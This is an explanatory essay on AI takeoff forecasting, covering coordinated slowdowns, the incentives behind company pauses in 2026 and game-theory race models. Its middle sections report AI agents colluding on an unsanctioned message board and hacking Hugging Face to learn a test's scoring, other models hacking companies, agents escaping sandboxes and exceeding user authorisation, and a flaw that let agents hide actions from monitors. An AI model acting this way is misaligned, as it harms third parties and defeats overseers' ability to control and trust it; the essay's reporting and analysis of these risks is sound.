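# Business-as-usual and coordinated scenarios in AI takeoff forecasting

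## What takeoff forecasts assume about human choices

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. It ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters try to estimate when takeoff will start, how long it will last and whether it will go well for people. The answers depend partly on technical matters, such as how much a better research assistant speeds up research, and partly on what the people who build, fund and govern AI decide to do. Every forecaster therefore makes assumptions about those decisions, even if they don't state them.

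In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern it. Amodei has an interest in believing this because his company builds AI, but his point is hard to fault as it applies to forecasting. A single probability of disaster combines futures in which everyone hurries with futures in which governments step in, and it may describe none of them well. One remedy is a conditional forecast, which applies only under a stated condition, such as nobody slowing down.

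### How AI research feeds back into itself

Developers can improve AI by using more compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI) or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. AI can help with the research needed to find those algorithms.

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about the near future in which a fictional company gives its researchers AI assistants. With these assistants, the researchers make as much algorithmic progress in a week as they would make in a week and a half without them. They use the better algorithms in their next model, which is a better assistant, so the pace rises to twice and then three times what it would be without AI. At three times the pace, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes four months. This loop could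 become an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

AI that speeds up AI research may not produce runaway progress. The speed-up applies only to algorithms, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of current progress, and algorithms have limits too. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year with human researchers, and AI then makes the research a hundred times faster. The cost would halve every three or four days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all before diminishing returns and physical limits set in. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations run many times with different inputs, also produces a range of outcomes. In some runs AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows and superintelligence has to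 wait for more compute. The outcome depends largely on whether AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

The group's first big milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. A company has reached this milestone if it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is an AI that also matches the top human researcher in choosing what to study, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers.

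In late 2026, AI is helping to improve AI, but people are still involved. On 30 November, Amodei said that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same article cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The newest models' abilities are uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering eleven fields from chip design to law, but judged it bad at software engineering. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported on 1 December that unreleased Anthropic models had helped develop a new algorithm related to a widely used family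 of encryption methods.

A fast takeoff worries people mainly because safety work might not keep up. Misalignment, where an AI system has aims its developers did not intend, is hard to rule out. A company can write rules for a model and train the model on them, but, as the AI Futures Project points out, it has no way to check that the training worked. If misaligned systems became capable enough, they might gain control that humans could not take back, which is called AI takeover. Building a system safely rather than as fast as possible takes extra time, money or compute, known as the safety tax, so a developer who takes precautions may fall behind one who does not.

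### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, a scenario is one possible course of events told in detail, and a recommendation is a claim about what should happen. Readers confuse them because a dated story about AI can serve any of these purposes. *AI 2027* is a scenario that was meant to predict accurately and recommended nothing. The AI Futures Project followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, another dated story, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this one "a recommendation, not a prediction".

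Even a story written as a prediction is a poor guide to its authors' forecast. In November 2025 the group added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of general human ability, but that their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late) were somewhat later. A story has to use one date, so it can't show how a forecaster spreads probability over many. When that spread has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year typically comes before the median.

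Some scenario writers decline to give probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures to help officials test their policies, and treats the likelihood of each as outside its scope. The office argues that collecting data and calculating probabilities will not resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possibilities is unknown. The AI Futures Project does calculate probabilities. It admits that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, but argues that a model at least lets others see and change those guesses. Officials can test whether a policy would work in several futures without knowing how likely each one is, but someone deciding how much profit or growth to give up to avoid one of those futures needs an estimate of its probability.

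### From no coordination to full coordination

On the business-as-usual path, AI companies pursue their own near-term interests and no agreement or law slows the field as a whole. On the coordinated path, companies, governments or both jointly limit the pace or kind of AI development. Most of what companies did and proposed in 2026 falls between these two extremes.

The scenario closest to business as usual is a unilateral pause, in which one developer halts or delays work without any commitment from its rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The rest of the field did not pause, and between 9 and 18 November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI itself all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026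 AI Models* (2026). At the end of that month Anthropic announced its own delay. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) to improve later ones.

Companies can also act together. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. These endorsements were not binding, and in late November OpenAI complained that it still makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. It proposed shared capability thresholds that no developer would pass without first demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

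National rules would take the choice away from the companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a US law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and would let regulators block a training run they judged too dangerous. Such a law would bind a company and its domestic rivals, but not developers in China.

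The most coordinated scenarios involve treaties, which differ considerably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example agreement to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper concedes that the agreement would give up the US technological lead and that verification (checking that parties comply, without having to trust them) might leak sensitive information. The deal in *AI 2040* is looser. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries slowly continue to scale up their systems.

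How far along this range the world needs to go depends largely on lead time, which is how long a leading developer or country could stop before the next one catches up. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He interprets Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. They seem to disagree more about how long the safety work will take than about China.

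Few people have the power to make these choices. A handful of companies build the most capable models. Their investors want a return, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The companies' staff do not always share the investors' priorities. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chip makers and data centre owners control the supply of compute. The US and Chinese governments can regulate or subsidise all of these companies, and the Government Office for Science expects the two countries to lead separate spheres of influence. Many of the people who would have to order a slowdown would lose by it. At the turning point of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the company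 leaders and defence officials who decide whether to keep racing stand to lose a lot of power if they hold back.

### Why business as usual does not mean little change

"Business as usual" describes how people behave, though it is easily mistaken for a description of the results. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, denies that the results will be business as usual in any future. In *The future of AI*, it argues that even wide adoption of existing AI can change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. In its Plateau scenario, for example, AI research runs into technical limits, but AI still affects many people. In one ending, AI stocks crash while coding assistants and digital companions each attract tens of millions of users. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, hackers take up the uncensored versions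 that follow, and a wave of ransomware overwhelms retailers and local governments. These events are invented, so they are not evidence that CFG is right, but the UK office reached a similar judgement by a different route. The lowest score on its capability scale still represents AI substantially more capable than today's.

Things would change even if AI development slowed down. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but added that progress "will still seem fast".

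The Government Office for Science treats global cooperation as one of six critical uncertainties, alongside capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, and labour displacement. The office scored each from 1 to 5 and combined different scores into five scenarios for 2030. A cooperation score of 1 means that rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict. At 5, nations still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared standards for governing it. Even the highest score therefore does not require nations to jointly limit the pace of development.

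Cooperation and speed also vary together in this set of scenarios. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China are in an arms race that pushes safety aside, and misaligned systems hide their goals. Cooperation scores low there but high in Augmented Growth, where AI progress continues at its current rate and it remains difficult to confirm that countries keep to the standards. No scenario combines a takeoff with strong cooperation. That may be a sensible design for testing British policy, but readers cannot tell from it whether cooperation would have made Take-Off slower or safer.

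CFG built its scenarios from the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions, discarding those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One condition is a multilateral AI safety agreement in which at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of models above some threshold. This is far stronger than a 5 on the British scale. Because the condition is yes-or-no, partial measures such as OpenAI's pause, a set of thresholds shared among companies and an American waiting-period law would all count as "no".

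CFG also excluded every combination with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without very rapid progress. If that is right, forecasters cannot predict people's choices before considering the technology, since those choices depend on what the technology can do.

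## Why a company acting alone keeps going, and when it stops

### The commercial loop

For an AI company, deciding whether to slow down is also a decision about money, because the research loop is part of a commercial one. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on compute. It uses some of that compute to serve customers and the rest for research, which AI is already speeding up. The research leads to a better model, which attracts more customers and investors.

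Outsiders can put numbers on most of these steps because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A group of customers who had been spending $100 on its Claude models was spending about $900 a year later. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, compared with twice revenue a year earlier. Half-year figures aren't normally audited, so these are best treated as unaudited.

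The revenue figure for July to September is less certain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives $16.8 billion and credits Bloomberg. This fits Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company claims more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the twelve months to September. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so its revenue for those twelve months was roughly $35 billion. Subtracting revenue for the first half of 2026 and a rough estimate for the last quarter of 2025 leaves about $17 billion.

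Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of its business because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic's valuation rose, which made the notes that its investors can convert into shares more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million.

Investors have so far given Anthropic much more than it has used. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion. Its listing on 19 November, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts and has put off its listing until 2027. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026),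 which gives no source for the figure. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers even larger sums. The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, though some are conditional. The Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements alone, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion however little it uses. It will also pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A pause in training would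 not stop these bills, but it would free some chips for serving customers or for safety research, so it would waste less money than the size of the bills suggests.

The loop also works against a company that falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards. He mainly blames customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, although others blame the season. He also concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that getting AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He is a critic of Anthropic, but a company would be unlikely to exaggerate that dependence to its future shareholders.

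Progress would still slow if investors stopped paying for compute, even if nobody decided it should. By October, investors had begun to doubt that spending on data centres and chips would pay off soon enough. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, Khaleej Times reported, based on a Reuters story that does not name the investors.

### Who pays for a pause and who benefits

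A company that pauses alone loses sales and perhaps its lead, while the resulting safety benefits everyone, including the competitors who kept going.

A firm that cares only about money may refuse a pause that is worth far more to society than it costs, because the firm can lose at most its own value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm is worth $1 trillion, and that a pause would cost it $50 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The pause is worth 1% of $1 trillion to the firm, or $10 billion, so the firm would refuse. If the catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, the same pause is worth $1 trillion to society, twenty times what it costs.

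The firm breaks even when the pause removes 5 percentage points of risk ($50 billion divided by $1 trillion). Society breaks even at 0.05 points ($50 billion divided by $100 trillion). If a pause would remove an amount of risk between those two points, society would want it and the firm would refuse it. The firm's break-even point is 100 times society's because society has 100 times as much to lose. Changing the cost of the pause moves both points but leaves that ratio the same.

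Real firms care about more than money, if only because their founders and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders are also unusually free to accept a loss. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to remove Anthropic's leaders for pausing, but they could still sell their shares, which would make the next round of compute harder to pay for.

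The example also assumes that the pause makes the world safer. If a less careful rival takes the customers and the lead, the pause may reduce risk by much less than a point, or even increase it.

### When caution pays for itself

For smaller accidents, the firm's interests can be much closer to society's. If a faulty AI system does $2 billion of damage and a court makes the developer pay for it, the developer has good reason to spend money preventing the next one. Liability can't work that way for a $100 trillion catastrophe, because a firm worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Even modest harm often goes uncompensated. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay by a writer at OpenAI and Harvard, points out that a security bug costs a software developer nothing until someone exploits it, and that even then other people often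 bear the cost.

Customers also reward some kinds of caution. Many now pay for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, and nobody wants an agent that exceeds its permissions. But the persistence that makes an agent useful can also make it dangerous. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A company has commercial reasons to fix this before it sells the model. Those reasons are weaker for a model it uses only for its own research, because no customers will complain. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*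 (2026), a Brazilian account of reporting by Axios.

A company's interests come closest to everyone else's on security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the product without paying for the research. A developer will want to prevent this whether it worries about terrorists or competitors.

Staff can also push a company towards caution, because they are few and hard to replace. Anthropic tries to use this to influence its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain that to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and employees said some unreleased models had become harder to control.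 The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Staff pressure had evidently put a general halt on the agenda, but the companies had not yet decided on either step for the whole next generation.

### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

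The new condition limits the promise to the situation in which it is easiest to keep. That situation may be rare, because by Amodei's own account American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The old pledge was also a weak guarantee, since Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, as it has now done.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's results and trains the model to produce more of those that score higher. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work in isolation, and in many of the training environments it gave them no internet access or way to contact each other. OpenAI reports that a message board emerged among them anyway, and that one research model was the main source of what followed.

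In July some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own systems were responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

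Only a good score was at stake for the agents, and the damage fell on another company. A critic of unrestrained competition would have predicted roughly this, but OpenAI also had a great deal to lose, because it had shown customers and governments that it could not contain its own research models.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta admitted that its Muse model had hacked a company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. With four developers affected, worried customers had no obviously safer supplier to switch to, so a careless developer was less likely to lose them.

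### Pauses and delays since July

A "pause" can mean that a company stops training, doing research, releasing new models or selling existing ones. The Windows on Theory essay lists six such activities. It warns that pausing only new models could make competition fiercer, because companies would try to win as many customers as possible before the pause ended. Every pause in 2026 was partial, because the companies kept selling the models they had already released.

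OpenAI paused first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its training. The pause applied to reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, and OpenAI said openly that other research continued.

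Anthropic said on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited that delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

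OpenAI's September pause was broader and shorter. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It had found no route out that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

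No outside body approved the restart. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, announced that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

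During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it stayed within what users had authorised. The company never released that version. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing.

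On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns patterns from a huge amount of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and building computer systems that better protect its model weights. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, the delay will continue.

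| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident; signs of dangerous cyber ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs, other research, sales | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic suspended some of its own training |
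| Anthropic, around August | Followed the discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations | External hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Sales | Several weeks | OpenAI paused after its own incident |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Sales | Unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in early September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales; tests of its own defences | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
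| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had authorised | Release of that version | Work on its successor | Seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic and Google released new flagship models in November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new advanced models | Sales; safety and security work | At least six weeks for pretraining | OpenAI had just widened access to its GPT-6.2 models |

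The start of the August hold on OpenAI's largest run is hard to date, but the company gave the restart date in *Path to Astra*, published in September. Reuters and 9to5Google reported the two launches that took place during OpenAI's September pause.

### How much the companies gave up

Read charitably, this record shows that companies will slow down even when it hurts them. Anthropic's latest delay is the best evidence. The company had no new incident to respond to, had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and was about to start paying for all of its SpaceXAI capacity. The delay also went further than some of Anthropic's critics had expected. In October thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too, but a month later it delayed its next model alone. OpenAI gave up a finished model and let a rival launch a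 new flagship while OpenAI's own training was stopped.

Most of the same facts also fit a more sceptical reading. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Each followed an embarrassing failure and ended once the company had made the repairs it thought necessary. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks much like ordinary quality control, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The only evidence of how much the delays hurt the companies comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in sounding responsible.

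Anthropic's delay may also be smaller than it sounds. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be an egregious move and that someone inside would expose it. A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the transfer of researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice whatever happened to the training schedule. The transfer is probably the better thing to watch, because a company can easily rearrange a schedule that nobody outside has seen, but it is harder to hide whether several teams have changed jobs.

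A rough calculation suggests that self-interest alone could justify a six-week delay. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion, or 0.6% of that. If the delay cost this much, it would pay for itself by cutting the chance of an accident that destroyed the company by 0.6 percentage points, which does not seem far-fetched after the summer of 2026. By the same method, a year's pause would cost about $67 billion and have to cut that chance by more than 5 points. The true cost of a short delay could be lower, because Anthropic is still selling its existing models, and a year's pause could cost much more, because rivals would have released several better models by then. This crude estimate suggests why a company might choose to stop for weeks but refuse to stop for years.

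Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, adding about $180 billion to the company's value. This is weak evidence of how investors view delays, because other news may have moved the price, and investors may have taken the need for stronger security before training as a sign that the model would be very good. Still, it counts against the idea that shareholders always force companies to hurry. The announcement did less for Anthropic's standing among people who worry about AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once regarded as its closest ally.

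No company has yet paused long enough for a rival to overtake it permanently. Until one does, sincere concern and prudent business could each explain the events of 2026, and forecasters can't infer from those events which would prevail if a pause meant a serious loss for the company.

### The companies' case for staying at the frontier

Amodei argues that when several companies can build powerful AI, a responsible one can reduce the risk more by staying at the front than by stopping. It can publish safety techniques for others to copy. It can also use competition for staff and customers to spread good practices, which is the purpose of his request to new recruits. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

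He admits that the strategy works best for the leader, and that a company that takes the lead speeds up everyone else. He thinks Anthropic has made mistakes in managing this, but that its record vindicates the approach and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes AI could do a great deal of good and can be built safely, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

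RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic stops for good and leaves the field to the other company, the chance of a bad outcome rises by 20 percentage points. A delay that gave the rival a one-in-five chance of getting there first would have to raise the chance of things going well if Anthropic gets there first from 80% to 85% to break even. Six weeks spent on security might achieve that, but nobody knows, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the rival.

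The weakest part of this case is the company's guess that it is more careful than its competitors. Its leaders are poor judges of that, and they stand to become rich if they decide it is true. The leaders of several companies can sincerely believe it at the same time, and the argument can then keep all of them going even if none of them is greedy.

The Windows on Theory essay makes a different case, which doesn't require any company to be better than the rest. Its author thinks that wide release has spread the benefits of AI and taught developers about its risks. He worries that keeping the best systems for a few insiders would concentrate power, and that a laboratory could miss dangerous failures that millions of users might have spotted. This is a good argument against continuing to train ever more capable models while hiding them from the public, but not against pausing training.

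Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot safeguard. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met, even though it would lose by stopping.

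## How race models link rivalry, lead and safety

A company deciding whether to pause has to guess what its rivals will do, and its rivals have the same problem. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Several economists and political scientists have used it to model races for a dangerous technology. Their models leave out nearly everything about AI and mostly use invented numbers, so they can't produce a forecast. They are useful for checking whether popular claims, such as that a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, follow from the assumptions behind them.

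### A race between two teams

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

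Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and they know each other's capabilities. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety level to just below the leader's safety level minus the lead. Its AI would then succeed with roughly that probability. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the leader's safety level, and the follower values that success at 1 minus its enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if:

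leader's safety − lead > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

This simplifies to:

leader's safety > lead ÷ enmity

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach the same result as a special case of a broader model, and they also work out the follower's safety level. With a lead of 0.2, the formulas give:

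| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.4 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.5, for example, the follower could overtake with a safety level of just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower. Staying behind would be worth only 0.25, half the leader's safety level.

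The follower never wins this race, but it makes the race dangerous because the leader has to guard against it. Doubling the lead reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the enmity. A policy that widens a country's lead but makes its rival more hostile, as restrictions on chip exports might, could therefore leave the danger unchanged.

### More teams and more information

To estimate the danger before anyone knows who will lead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

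| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the danger rises because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

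A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports them on this. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human ability in all areas. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average, presumably because they expect to lose even more if a rival gets there first.

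Information about capability can make a race more dangerous because a team that knows it is nearly level with its rival can decide the race by cutting its safety a little. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has an even chance against a single rival, and the same cut makes it only slightly more likely to win while making any victory riskier. Information also shows when one team is far enough ahead to be careful, but when enmity is high this doesn't make up for the extra danger in close races. When enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full information and 78% with private information.

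The result also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory and teams have less reason to make it. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, full information is more dangerous than private information only if luck plays a fairly small part. The two are equally dangerous when a team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 77% of the time. If luck matters more than that, openness about capabilities makes the race safer.

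They expect luck to matter most early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and least when a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the second case, since companies mainly scale up and refine existing methods. If so, publishing detailed comparisons of rival models could make a close race worse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the opposite danger with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The country rushed to build its own missiles, and when it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The example shows how secrecy can start a race between unequal rivals, but it doesn't test the researchers' model because they chose it as an illustration.

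### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it can be sure the other will too, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

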